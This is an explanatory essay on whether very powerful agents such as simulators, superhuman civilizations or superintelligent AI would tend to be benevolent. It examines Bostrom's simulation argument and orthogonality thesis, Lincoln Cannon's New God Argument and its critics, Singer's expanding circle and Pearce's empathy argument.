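# Does great power tend toward benevolence? The case of posthumans and superintelligence

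## What the question asks

Theologians, philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether a very powerful agent would tend to treat weaker beings well. The agent might be a god, a civilization much older than ours, the distant descendants of humanity, or a machine. In each case the weaker beings cannot force the agent to do anything, so their fate depends mostly on what the agent wants.

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) described one such agent in enough detail to reason about. Suppose a civilization with enormous computers runs a simulation of human history, detailed enough that the people inside it are conscious, and suppose we are those people. The simulators would have made everything we see. They could monitor the beliefs in every human brain and break what we take to be the laws of physics. They could also switch the simulation off,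 and might do so if we started building giant computers of our own, because simulating us could then need too much computing power. Bostrom compares the simulators to gods, but *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) stresses that they would be natural beings, subject to the laws of their own level of reality and possibly finite.

This description leaves open whether the simulators are kind. They could be historians, or bored, or devoted to our welfare. If we know only that they can create and end worlds, we can reason only from that power and from whatever it takes to acquire and keep it. The dispute is about whether we can infer anything about their character from these.

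Benevolence here means acting for the good of others, including those who are weaker. Some authors call this "compassion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfect Goodness* says that a morally good being favors the well-being of humans and at least some other sentient creatures, so a being that is indifferent to their suffering falls short even if it isn't cruel. The entry quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought that calling a god's goodness wholly different in kind from ours was a roundabout way of admitting that God may not be good. The same applies to simulators and machines, because if "benevolent" could mean whatever a superior being does, the question would be settled by definition.

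### Necessarily, probably, or under conditions

People who think great power is benevolent may mean any of three things, and evidence against one of them often leaves the others standing.

The boldest claim is that a powerful enough agent must be good. Richard Swinburne (2022), in *God's Moral Goodness*, defends it for the limiting case, an omnipotent person. He argues that such a person knows which actions are good, and that believing an action to be good already involves some motivation to do it (a view called moral internalism). Humans often fail to act on that motivation because they also have inclinations they never chose, but an omnipotent being would have no such inclinations. It would therefore do the best action available, or one of several equally good ones if they tie for best. If there is no best action, it would do a good one. For example, there is no best number of stars to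 create if more would always be better. The philosopher Mark Murphy rejects this argument.

A single possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goals can exist in our universe. If so, superintelligence does not guarantee benevolence. This does not refute Swinburne, whose conclusion depends on omnipotence and on freedom from unchosen inclinations. But his conclusion does not apply to Bostrom's simulators, who are not omnipotent and may have many inclinations they did not choose.

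A more modest claim is that powerful agents would *probably* be benevolent. A single cruel one would not refute this, just as one smoker who lives to a hundred does not refute the link between smoking and early death. Evidence against the claim would have to show that powerful agents turn out cruel or indifferent about as often as kind, or that the process supposed to favor kind ones does not work. Nobody has observed a superhuman civilization, so everyone in this debate has to argue from mechanisms or from weaker stand-ins such as human states and present-day AI models.

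Or the claim may be conditional: great power is benevolent if something else is true. Lincoln Cannon's *New God Argument Version 4.0* (2026) combines this with the probable version. It concludes that superhuman civilizations would probably be more compassionate than we are if ours survives to become one and then spreads power out. A cruel dictator who answers to no one isn't evidence against this conclusion, because his power is centralized. A counterexample would be a civilization that met the conditions but was no more compassionate than we are, such as a group of mutually dependent powers that cooperated with each other and tormented everyone else.

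Conditional claims are easier to defend, but we learn nothing about the actual world from them until someone shows that the condition holds. Cannon assumes that humanity will survive and decentralize, and thinks we may have practical and moral reasons to trust these assumptions, but does not try to prove them. "More compassionate than we are" is also a low standard, because a civilization could meet it and still do terrible things.

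### Intelligence, power and the agents that have them

A careless definition of intelligence can settle the question in advance. If being intelligent includes seeing what is right and caring about it, then a superintelligence is good by definition. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses intelligence to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which leaves open whether intelligence brings good conduct with it. He illustrates this with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all about pains that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man will accept agony on Tuesday to avoid a twinge on Wednesday. This may be irrational, but it doesn't make him unintelligent, since he may be excellent at arranging his life to get what he wants.

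Power is the ability to achieve one's aims, whether or not others agree. Intelligence often helps an agent get power, but an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other, as with a brilliant prisoner or a dull heir to a throne. A superintelligence is an agent far better than any human at reaching its goals across almost all domains, whatever those goals are.

A superhuman civilization is one that descends from a civilization like ours and exceeds it in intelligence and power. The terms have changed over time. Bostrom's 2003 paper describes a "posthuman" stage, at which humankind has acquired most of the technology that we can already show to be physically possible. *New God Argument Version 3.3* (Cannon 2016) merged "superintelligent posthumanity" into "superhumanity", and Cannon now often writes "superhuman civilization". The Compassion Argument, the part of Cannon's argument that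 deals with character, was called the Charity Argument and the Benevolence Argument in earlier versions (Cannon, *Compassion Argument*).

The last term, "singleton", concerns how power is distributed. Bostrom (2005) introduced it in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its territory. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly machine that mostly stays out of sight. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

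Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broader than the debate needs, because it also covers a world in which every advanced culture has come to hold the same values, even if no one is in charge. A universe of independent civilizations that had all converged on compassion would then be a singleton, and Cannon's contrast between centralized power and compassion would no longer hold. In the narrower and more useful sense, a singleton is a single decision-maker (a person, a group or a machine) that no rival can effectively oppose. The opposite is decentralized power, where no agent can get what it needs without the cooperation of others.

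### The simulation argument

Bostrom had a reason for taking simulators seriously. Assume that a computer running the right program would be conscious. On Bostrom's estimates, simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations, and a computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10^42 every second. A single such machine could therefore run through all of human history with less than a millionth of one second's work. From this Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

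1. Almost no civilization at our level of development ever reaches technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilization runs a significant number of simulations of people like its ancestors.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Let *p* be the fraction of civilizations that reach maturity, *q* the fraction of mature civilizations interested in running simulations of their ancestors, and *N* the average number of simulations each interested civilization runs. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then *pqN* / (*pqN* + 1). If only one civilization in a thousand matures, only one in a thousand of those is interested, and each of these runs a billion simulations, then *pqN* is 1,000, and about 99.9% of all such people live in simulations. Since we can't tell which group we belong to, we should conclude that we are probably in the larger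 one. This conclusion fails only if *p* or *q* is so close to zero that even an enormous *N* cannot make up for it.

The argument does not establish which of the three possibilities is true. In 2003, Bostrom suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among them. He now gives a "substantial probability" to our being in a simulation but declines to put a number on it, and he thinks many people who find one of the possibilities obvious are overconfident. Even if we are in a simulation, it does not follow that the simulators are benevolent, which would need a separate argument.

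### Kindness that pays and kindness for its own sake

A powerful agent might treat others well because it benefits from doing so, for example because they can reward or punish it. This is instrumental benevolence. Or it might care about their good for its own sake, which is intrinsic benevolence.

The two often produce the same act. God and the Good Life's *Do Your Duty*, a teaching essay built around extracts from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork* of 1785, includes Kant's example of a shopkeeper who does not overcharge an inexperienced customer. Where there is a lot of trade, a prudent merchant keeps one fixed price for everybody, because cheating is bad for business. A merchant who cared about the customer would charge exactly the same price. Nobody standing at the counter could tell which of them was serving. (Kant's own standard is stricter than the one used here. He gave full moral credit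 only to acts done from duty, so a merchant who was simply warm-hearted would miss out. Intrinsic benevolence takes in the warm-hearted merchant and the dutiful one alike.)

The difference between being kind for personal advantage and being kind out of care matters when nobody can reward or punish. Simulators may themselves be living in a simulation, whose makers may be living in another, and so on down to a base level with real hardware. Bostrom points out that every simulator above the base is subject to sanctions from more powerful beings at lower levels. But a civilization that *knows* it is at the base will face no sanctions if it fills its simulations with misery. If it was kind only to gain rewards or avoid punishment, it no longer has a reason to be kind, whereas a civilization that cared about its creatures has the same reason as before.

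Bostrom suggests that perhaps nobody could ever know they were at the base, in which case even the base civilization has a reason to behave ethically. That strengthens everyone else's reason to do so, in what Bostrom calls a "truly virtuous circle". But this argument supports only instrumental benevolence. It also works only on agents who take the possibility of judgment seriously, and only if the judges would reward kindness rather than something else.

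Joshua Fox drew the same distinction for machines, calling intrinsic benevolence "axiomatic". According to *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010), Fox observed that instrumental benevolence depends on others' capacity to monitor, punish and reward, and that humans may have no such capacity over a superintelligence. *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) also considers a route between instrumental and intrinsic benevolence, through benevolent dispositions that endure. Bostrom describes how something like this might happen. If potential partners can inspect an agent's goals and will deal only with an agent they can trust, the agent may benefit from adopting a final goal of keeping its commitments. It would then keep them even after the incentive had gone. Keeping commitments is not yet benevolence, but the case shows that a motive adopted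 for instrumental reasons can become intrinsic.

### Who has asked, and what they answer

Religious transhumanists ask the question about God and about our descendants. They want to use technology to take humanity beyond its present limits, and they see this as part of their faith. Cannon, who co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006, developed the New God Argument with Joseph West, and it has become popular among religious transhumanists.

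The question has practical importance in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence because it bears on whether we should send messages into space. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, point out that humans have had radio for only about a century. Any civilization we meet is therefore likely to be much older and stronger, and it would control how contact went. They sort the possible outcomes into beneficial, neutral, intentionally harmful and unintentionally harmful, but decline to estimate probabilities. They also distinguish selfish civilizations, which value only their own interests, from universalist ones, which give equal weight to whatever they value wherever it occurs. A universalist civilization isn't necessarily benevolent, though. If it valued ecosystems above all, it might decide that Earth would be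 better off without us.

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, ask whether a system would behave well simply because it is intelligent or whether someone has to design it to.

The answers fall into a few positions. Cannon holds that civilizations whose compassion does not keep pace with their power tend to destroy themselves, so the ones that last are compassionate. Some moral realists, who believe that certain moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants, expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to discover those truths and act on them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Others think the danger is power that nobody can check, whoever holds it.

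Bostrom's thesis and Cannon's claim could both be true, because the first is about which agents are possible and the second is about which ones last. In 2010 Cannon completely agreed with Fox that we should engineer benevolence into a superintelligence rather than wait for it to emerge, but doubted that a superintelligence without benevolence could persist for long.

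## The argument that only compassionate civilizations survive

*Theological Implications of the New God Argument* (Cannon, 2010), a talk to the Society for Mormon Philosophy and Theology, traces the history of weapons. By Cannon's dates, our ancestors used spears for millions of years before they hardened the points with fire, but gunpowder preceded the first nuclear attack by less than a thousand years. Defenses fell further behind as gunpowder breached walls and missiles crossed oceans, and there is still no practical defense against a nuclear explosion. Cannon's explanation for our survival is that the people with the weapons have been benevolent enough, partly out of self-interest, to hold back. As the gap between attack and defense widens, a civilization will need more benevolence to survive.

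Two years earlier, Cannon, Joseph West and Chris Bradford had asked an audience to imagine a planet-destroying weapon that costs a few dollars to make (presentation transcribed by Cannon in *The New God Argument Begins*, 2008). They said doom would be almost certain if such a weapon existed and our benevolence and defenses were no better than today's.

Suppose a thousand people each hold a weapon that can end civilization, and each has a one in ten thousand chance of using it in any given year. Their civilization has only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a century. If each holder's yearly chance falls to one in a million, the civilization has about a 90% chance of lasting that long. So if we came across a civilization that had lived with such weapons for a thousand years, we could infer that the people holding them were very restrained. Reckless civilizations would already have destroyed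 themselves, so we would not need to believe that intelligence makes anyone kind or that the universe favors the good.

The argument's greatest strength is that it is only about which civilizations survive, not what any particular powerful agent wants. The presenters in 2008 called benevolence probably necessary for survival but not sufficient, since an asteroid can destroy even a kind civilization.

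### Version 4.0

Cannon published the current version in July 2026. It has three premises, each with a name:

1. Courage: our civilization probably will not die out before it evolves into a superhuman one.
2. Alignment: either our civilization probably will die out first, or it will become superhuman and probably centralize power, or superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are.
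3. Decentralization: once we are a superhuman civilization, we probably will decentralize power.

Courage rules out extinction, and Decentralization rules out centralized power. The only option left in the Alignment premise is the argument's conclusion, that superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are.

Nearly all the argument's substance is in Alignment. Courage and Decentralization are hopes about our future, and Cannon acknowledges that Courage may be false. Alignment is a claim about how the world works, that a civilization that survives and spreads out its power must become better than we are. The reason, according to *Why Decentralization Is Essential to Human Thriving* (Cannon, 2021), is that agents who need each other's cooperation have to plan for it, which makes them more predictable than agents who can take what they want.

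"Compassion" has an unusual meaning here. Cannon defined it in 2016 as a capacity to help with goals or to refrain from thwarting them. Taken literally, that is far too easy to satisfy, because a torturer has the capacity to refrain. Cannon presumably means a disposition to use the capacity. In *New God Argument Version 3.4* (Cannon, 2019), he explained that the term refers to behavior and that the argument does not need anyone to feel anything. So the compassion in the conclusion could be entirely instrumental.

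The Compassion Argument is one half of the New God Argument. The other half, the Creation Argument, has the same structure and shares the Courage premise. Either we will probably die out before becoming a superhuman civilization, or we probably won't create many worlds that emulate our evolutionary history once we become one, or a superhuman civilization probably created our world. Cannon then assumes that we probably will create many such worlds, which he calls the Fecundity Assumption, and concludes that our world probably has a creator. This generalizes Bostrom's simulation argument, because the worlds don't have to be computer simulations. They could also be engineered planets or something stranger. In 2010 Cannon reported that he and West had conferred with Bostrom to confirm that the reasoning could be generalized this way.

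The God Conclusion combines two claims, that superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than we are and that one of them probably created our world. Cannon thinks such a creator may qualify as God in some religions, including his own, Mormonism, whose founder, Joseph Smith, taught that God was once as we are now. Without the Compassion Argument, the creator's character would be unknown, as it is in Bostrom's argument.

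### Eighteen years of revisions

In *Evolution of the New God Argument*, Cannon (2019) suggests that he numbers the versions of his argument because he is a software engineer. The part about compassion has changed the most, and most of the changes respond to a weakness.

Presenters at the 2008 Sunstone Symposium in Salt Lake City gave three "charity arguments" to an audience of about 50 people. According to the Charity Argument from Angels, any advanced civilization within reach could presumably destroy us as easily as we could destroy an anthill, so our continued progress indicates that our neighbors are at least minimally benevolent. The presenters ranked this argument the weakest of the three. Most people leave most anthills alone because they don't care about ants, so indifference explains our survival just as well.

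The Charity Argument from Faith was about weapons, while the Charity Argument from Creation was about how creators treat their creations. The second argument held that a civilization that creates worlds will realize that it probably lives in a created world too, and will treat its creatures as it hopes its own creator will treat it. Bostrom had already suggested that fear of punishment might motivate such treatment. The presenters were more persuaded by the idea that creators might love their creations as parents love their children.

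*New God Argument Version 2.0* (Cannon, 2010) kept only the argument about weapons and called it the "Benevolence Argument". Cannon said the others still had merit but this one best suited a formal argument. Its key premise was that posthumans' destructive capacity had probably increased faster than their defensive capacity. The cut made the argument tidier but removed the only part that gave creators a reason to be kind to creatures who could never threaten them.

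An obvious objection is that there will always be cruel people. A blogger writing as "Vblogger", a Latter-day Saint who thought transhumanism incompatible with Mormonism, pointed to humanity's serious ethical failings. Cannon (2010) replied in *Perspective on the Benevolence Argument* that not everyone has to improve, as long as improvement happens "on the whole and among the empowered", so a civilization can contain many cruel people if they don't control the weapons.

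This answers Vblogger, but it fits some futures better than others. If nine governments have the weapons, only those nine have to behave, but if anyone can build the weapon for a few dollars, everyone is empowered, and good behavior on average is no protection. If 999 of the thousand holders in the earlier example were perfectly safe and the last had a 10% chance per year of using the weapon, the civilization would be even less likely to last a century than when all of them were slightly dangerous. When anyone can build the weapon, either everyone has to be restrained or someone has to be able to stop those who aren't.

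Cannon (2014), in *New God Argument Version 3.0*, tried something quite different. This experimental version left weapons out altogether. Posthumans would grow compassionate by "connecting experientially" with their creations, and so would probably be more compassionate toward us than we can imagine. It is the only numbered version whose conclusion is explicitly about how our creators feel toward *us*. Unfortunately, Cannon put the claim that posthumans would cultivate compassion in this way among the assumptions, so a skeptic had little reason to accept it. (He also dropped the Angel Argument, a separate argument that advanced civilizations probably exist already. If one of them made our world, that follows anyway.)

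*New God Argument Version 3.1* (Cannon, 2015), published in the journal *Theology and Science*, brought back weapons but dropped the comparison with defenses. Cannon now assumed only that our descendants would have more destructive capacity than we have. That is easier to believe, since it doesn't require forecasting whether weapons will outpace defenses. It also weakens the link to compassion, because a civilization with terrible weapons and excellent defenses could survive without becoming any kinder.

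Two months later, in *New God Argument Version 3.2* (Cannon, 2015), he added the word "decentralized". He recognized that highly centralized destructive capacity might grow enormously without requiring more cooperation or compassion, although he thought this unlikely. In the earlier example, if one person instead of a thousand holds the weapon, with the same one in ten thousand chance of using it each year, the civilization has a 99% chance of lasting the century even if nobody in it becomes a better person.

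Version 3.4, in 2019, replaced "decentralized destructive capacity" with "decentralized power", and Cannon explained more fully why it should lead to compassion. He argued that all agents need resources, whatever their goals, so they end up in the same places competing for the same things, where they can either fight or cooperate. Agents of roughly equal power are more likely to cooperate. As their power grows, they pose a greater risk to one another and have more need to cooperate, and cooperation at its limit is "practically indistinguishable from compassion". Without decentralization, he expected either mutual destruction or a singleton.

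A friend had objected that compassion is a feeling, and people often feel it without acting on it. Cannon replied that compassion was the effect in his argument, not the cause. He argued that the balance of power pushes agents to cooperate, whatever desires they start with. The friend also advised him to claim only that superhumans would be compassionate enough not to destroy each other. Cannon partly agreed, writing that survival at any given level of decentralized power requires only a certain amount of cooperation. But he expected that amount to keep rising because power keeps rising.

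Version 4.0 of the argument explicitly includes "singleton" among the ways things could go wrong. Cannon now regards the older formulations as weaker special cases of the new one, which is generous to some of them and unfair to others. The new argument covers more kinds of power than the old one but fewer kinds of civilization. In 2010 he concluded that any posthumans who had survived an arms race like ours were probably benevolent, including dictatorships. He no longer claims this about dictatorships.

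### Does the conclusion follow?

Marek Wójtowicz, a philosopher at the University of Silesia, gave the argument its most careful logical examination in *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God* (2025). He worked with version 3.3, whose relevant premises were about decentralized destructive capacity, but his results carry over to version 4.0 with small changes.

Wójtowicz's main formal point is about the word "probably". To eliminate an option such as "we probably will centralize power", Cannon needs "we probably will decentralize power" to contradict it. The two contradict each other if "probably" means a probability above 50%, because an event and its opposite can't both be more likely than not. But people use the word loosely, and Wójtowicz cites a survey in which respondents gave it values from 0.45 to 0.85. If 0.45 counts as probable, an event and its opposite can both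 be probable, and the elimination fails. Cannon (2025), in *Marek Wójtowicz on the New God Argument*, accepted the 50% reading and did not see it as a problem. He was right, since most readers would have assumed that reading.

Wójtowicz also wondered whether "either ... or" meant that exactly one option could be true. Cannon said that more than one can be, and that the deduction works either way. This is also correct, because if all the options but one are ruled out, the remaining one must be true in both cases.

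So the deduction is valid, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because "probably" appears *inside* each option of the Alignment premise. Suppose our civilization survives. Let the probability that it decentralizes power be 0.6, and let the probability that it becomes more compassionate than we are, given that it decentralizes, be 0.75. Most people would call each of these steps probable. The probability of reaching compassion by this route is

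0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45

which is less than one half. Compassion is then not probable, unless centralized powers are sometimes compassionate too. Centralization has the remaining probability of 0.4. If *c* is the chance that a centralized power would be more compassionate than we are, the total is 0.45 + 0.4*c*, which exceeds one half only if *c* is more than one in eight.

The deduction is valid, but on these numbers its conclusion is improbable if *c* is zero, because the Alignment premise is then false. None of the premise's three options holds. Extinction is not probable, since we supposed that we survive, and neither is centralization at 0.4 or compassion at 0.45. A person could therefore agree with Cannon that decentralization usually leads to compassion, and with his assumption that we will probably decentralize, and still consistently reject his conclusion.

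Cannon could reply that the link is stronger than 0.75. If decentralization has a probability of 0.6 and no singletons are compassionate, the link would have to be above 0.83 to make a compassionate outcome more likely than not. If decentralization had a probability of 0.9, a link of 0.56 would be enough. He could also say that some singletons would be compassionate, and that only about one in eight would need to be. But then his argument would partly depend on the kindness of centralized powers, when its point is that we can't count on it.

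The probability is lower still if the question is what will happen to *us*, because we might not survive. The claim in Version 4.0 is only that we probably won't die out. If the probability of that is 0.7, the chance that humanity survives, decentralizes and becomes more compassionate is 0.7 × 0.45, or about 0.32. This last reduction doesn't apply to the conclusion about superhuman civilizations, which concerns what they would be like if there are any.

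Philosophers of religion debate a similar effect, known as Alvin Plantinga's Principle of Dwindling Probabilities. Thomas Crisp used something like it against the historical case for the resurrection of Jesus. McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, replied that Crisp was trying to evaluate a concrete argument from the armchair. Her caution applies here too, because 0.6 and 0.75 are made-up numbers and do not show that superhuman civilizations are unlikely to be compassionate. They only illustrate that individually probable premises don't guarantee a probable conclusion, so the argument needs an estimate of how probable each premise is.

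### From weapons to compassion

Wójtowicz's more damaging criticism is about content. He points out that once survival is assumed, the Compassion Argument reduces to the inference that superhumanity will have more decentralized destructive capacity and will therefore be more compassionate. He found the premise very realistic but Cannon's reasons for drawing the conclusion "hardly convincing". He had a point, since version 3.3 supported this step with only a sentence or two saying that humanity would otherwise stagnate or destroy itself.

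The word "stagnate" already allows for another outcome, a civilization that stops developing and stays as it is. As further evidence, Wójtowicz quotes Cannon's remark that records suggest violence fell and civil liberties improved as governments became more powerful. If so, that is encouraging, but a powerful government concentrates force. The trend would be evidence that people can become less violent under a strong central authority, which isn't the mechanism in the argument.

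The 2019 derivation from competition over resources is better than anything in the version that Wójtowicz examined, because it gives agents of roughly equal power a reason to cooperate. Whether the violent ones really are weeded out is a separate and mostly empirical question. But the derivation also raises a serious problem for the theological conclusion. Cannon wrote that if one agent is much more powerful than another, it is much harder, and maybe impossible, to predict whether the stronger one will cooperate or conquer. A civilization that can create worlds is much more powerful than the people living in one, so on Cannon's own account, it is much harder to predict how superhumans will treat us than how they will treat each other.

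Wójtowicz asked whom superhumanity would be compassionate toward, whether other superhumans, animals, or artificial intelligences. In his reply, Cannon agreed that "compassion" and the transitions within the argument need more explanation, but he did not say who would benefit.

Cannon offered the beginnings of an answer in 2019, when he suggested that creating new creators is a good way to keep power decentralized, which reduces the risk of conquest. A superhuman civilization might therefore want to raise weaker beings to its own level. This would be a reason to help creatures with the potential to become powerful, as Mormons believe humans have, but not creatures without it, such as mice. The argument also assumes that the powerful would welcome more rivals, when they might prefer to have few. The Charity Argument from Creation, which Cannon cut in 2010, would have helped more, because it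 gave creators a reason to treat their creatures well even if those creatures never became powerful.

### Can our descendants also be our creators?

Wójtowicz's boldest charge is that the New God Argument contradicts itself. Cannon assumes that humanity will evolve into superhumanity, then concludes that superhumanity created humanity. Wójtowicz argues that these can't both be true.

Superhumans can be both ancestors and descendants if there is more than one superhumanity. Cannon calls this "generational recursion" and compares it to a family, in which the same person can be both. A civilization evolves, becomes superhuman and creates a world, whose inhabitants may do the same. Everyone in the chain comes from superhumans and may become superhuman, but nobody creates their own ancestors.

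The wording of version 3.3 did make the charge understandable. Cannon defined humanity as all organisms of the species *Homo sapiens*, posthumanity as humanity's evolutionary descendants, and superhumanity as superintelligent posthumanity. With those definitions, "superhumanity created our world" can easily sound as if our own descendants created us. In 2015, before Wójtowicz wrote, Cannon had admitted that the phrase "superintelligent posthumanity" led some readers to think of time travel, but he hadn't found a better one. In version 4.0 he writes that "*a* superhuman civilization" created our world, and the indefinite article removes the apparent contradiction.

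Wójtowicz makes a related objection, that an argument for believing in superhumanity is pointless if it assumes superhumanity at the start. The objection fails for the same reason. Cannon assumes that superhumans will exist in our future and concludes that other superhumans existed in our past.

But separating our creators from our descendants leaves a gap in the argument. The premises about survival and decentralization are about us, not the civilization that made our world, if there is one. In 2010 Cannon bridged this gap by "assuming we're not unique". That is a reasonable starting point, and the Creation Argument adds some support, because creators who emulate their own past must once have lived through something like our history. Even so, our resolve to share power is no evidence of whether they shared theirs.

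The final step also has a gap. The God Conclusion states that superhuman civilizations probably are compassionate and that one of them probably created our world, but this does not imply that our creator is probably compassionate. If each claim had a probability of 0.6 and the two were independent, the chance that both are true would be 0.36. They may not be independent, because some civilizations may create far more worlds than others. If nine compassionate civilizations create one world each and a cruel one creates a thousand, nine out of ten superhuman civilizations are compassionate, but nearly everybody who lives in a created world has a cruel creator. To rule this out, Cannon would have to show that compassionate civilizations create at least their share of worlds, and the suffering in our world makes that harder to show.

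### Trust and prediction

Cannon offers reasons for trust rather than proof. The argument is that anyone who trusts that we will survive and decentralize power should also trust that superhuman civilizations would be more compassionate than we are.

Cannon has asked more of the reader over the years. In June 2015 he wrote that we might have reasons to behave as if humanity will survive, "or at least to consider its implications". By 2019 he was writing that we might have reasons to *trust* that this is true, and in 2026 he added "even to make it true". Someone can behave as if a claim is true while thinking it unlikely, but they can't trust it in Cannon's sense, because he defines trust as a belief that something is reliable or effective for achieving goals. A belief that something is reliable is a prediction about how it will behave, so it can be wrong like any other prediction.

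The practical reasons are good but limited. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *God & the Cosmic Host with Lincoln Cannon* lists the pragmatist philosopher William James among the writers who brought Cannon back to belief after almost a decade as an atheist, and James's influence on these reasons is easy to see. Some things become true only because people trusted that they could. In 2008 the presenters gave the example of a pile of materials at a dock, which will become a ship only if somebody believes it can and gets to work. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit Earth in five years, we ought to start building something to deflect it, and we would be more likely to do so if we thought it might work.

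This supports trust in things we can influence, such as whether humanity survives and whether we let power concentrate. Optimism about the asteroid is justified because it leads us to build the deflector. But it doesn't change the asteroid's mass, and if hope makes us guess the mass wrong, the deflector may not work. The character of a civilization that already exists is like the mass. If simulators are running our world, they are already kind, cruel or indifferent, and trusting them doesn't change that.

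The 2008 presentation, which Cannon transcribed, mixes up the two kinds of question. Bostrom had written that he hoped space probes would find no life on Mars. If life starts easily and yet we see no advanced civilizations, then something probably destroys most civilizations before they become advanced, and it probably lies ahead of us. (The economist Robin Hanson calls it the Great Filter.) The presentation advises anyone who does find that life is common to reaffirm that we probably won't go extinct, and therefore to trust that advanced civilizations are probable. It describes rejecting the gloomier explanation as our "moral responsibility". But a duty to work for survival is not evidence that we will survive, just as a surgeon's duty to try to save a patient is not evidence that the patient will live.

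The argument is more convincing as a demand for consistency. Many secular transhumanists expect humanity to gain enormous, widely shared power but have given little thought to whether people will behave any better. Cannon can fairly ask how they expect humanity to survive that. If they have no answer, they should expect more compassion, more centralization, or a more limited future. This conclusion doesn't depend on religious belief.

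Practical reasons can justify trying to make our descendants compassionate, and we may succeed. But those reasons don't show how a superhuman civilization that we had no part in shaping would treat us. To predict that, we would need evidence that power tends to be shared, that sharing it produces compassion often enough, and that the compassion extends to those who have nothing to offer in return.

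## The argument that greater intelligence brings greater moral concern

Cannon's argument does not explain why a powerful agent would care about creatures who have nothing to offer it. Some philosophers look for a reason in intelligence itself. If understanding the world well enough makes an agent care about others, its benevolence will be intrinsic and extend to the weak as well as the strong.

Many clever people are selfish, so these philosophers have to explain how knowing about other people's interests leads to caring about them. Their explanations differ a lot.

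### Singer's escalator

In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1981) imagines a member of a tribe who takes nuts that someone else gathered but insists that no one may take hers. When the others ask why the two cases differ, "because it benefits me" won't persuade them, so she needs a reason that the whole group could accept. She might say that great warriors deserve more nuts. This may be a pretext, but it commits her to giving more to anyone who fights as well as she does, and to taking less when her skills decline.

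Singer compares this kind of reasoning to an escalator, because people who step on for a few meters find it hard to get off before the end. Once the woman admits that her interests matter no more than her neighbor's, she can ask why her tribe's interests should matter more than another tribe's. "Because it is my tribe" is no better an answer than "because it is me". The same reasoning then extends to all of humanity and to animals that can feel pain.

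Progress can be uneven. France's revolutionary assembly let foreigners inherit property in 1790, but the Napoleonic Code soon limited this to citizens of countries that gave French citizens the same right, and France didn't lift the limit until 1819. But Singer points out that Jewish, Christian, Confucian and Indian teachers all arrived at versions of the golden rule, which would be surprising if ethics were only an evolved tendency to help relatives and people who help us. He also argues that natural selection hasn't eliminated concern for strangers, even though it can put people at a disadvantage, because the ability to see reasons for wider concern is the same as the ability to reason, which is too useful to lose.

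Singer expected rational, social beings "in some remote galaxy" to tend toward impartiality too, though he allowed that the constraints on this tendency might be much stronger there. He also conceded that people can see the impartial point of view without acting on it. Some swindlers reason brilliantly, and when he wrote, 94% of people in Britain did not give blood, though many of them reasoned at least as well as the donors.

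People can also use reasoning to justify judgments they have already made. In an afterword from 2011, Singer discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people about a brother and sister who slept together once, used two forms of contraception and came to no harm. Most people condemned it, and many kept condemning it after running out of reasons. The psychologist Paul Bloom gives racism as a counterexample. By three months, babies prefer faces of the race most familiar to them, yet many adults consciously refuse to act on such preferences and support laws against discrimination.

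A bigger problem for the case of superintelligence is that the woman in the story has to answer to her tribe. A singleton answers to no one, so it could take the nuts without claiming that this was right, and its beliefs would stay consistent. Singer might reply that it could still reason its way to impartiality alone. In an interview with High Profiles, he suggested that ethics may fundamentally be like the simple truths of mathematics, which people in every culture can work out. But a singleton could work out ethical truths without caring about them.

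### Understanding pain by feeling it

The transhumanist philosopher David Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, denies that an agent could fully understand suffering and not care. By "full-spectrum" superintelligence he means one that understands what it is like to be other creatures, as well as whatever an outside observer could calculate about them. His model is mirror-touch synesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone else being touched feel it on their own bodies. The argument runs roughly as follows:

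1. Other creatures' experiences are as real as our own, so an agent that cannot grasp them is ignorant of part of the world.
2. To grasp an experience fully is to represent what it is like from the inside, so that another's pain feels like one's own.
3. An agent that feels others' pain as its own cannot wantonly hurt them.
4. A full-spectrum superintelligence grasps the experiences of others fully.
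5. Therefore it would not wantonly hurt anyone.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Pearce himself raises the standard objection, that sociopaths know their victims suffer and don't care. A skilled torturer may understand pain very well, since he has to know what will hurt most.

Pearce replies that understanding comes in degrees, and that the torturer understands poorly. In *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), HedWeb's collection of his answers to critics on the online forum LessWrong, he considers someone who enjoys watching another creature panic. He argues that uncontrollable panic is not enjoyable for the one who feels it, so an observer who finds it enjoyable has misrepresented it. He compares the observer to a person with electrodes that make them find everything funny, even their own child drowning.

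This reply works well for sadists but less well for indifferent agents. Unlike a sadist, an agent that feels nothing when it models someone's agony adds no false pleasure. Pearce would say it has left something out, because being disturbing is part of what agony is. But the agent may not need the missing part, since a torturer or a tyrant mainly needs to predict what people will do. A designer could also separate the part of a machine that models suffering from the part that chooses its actions. G Gordon Worley III, commenting on the 2019 text, objected that humans model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, and saw no reason to expect this kind of empathy in an agent built differently.

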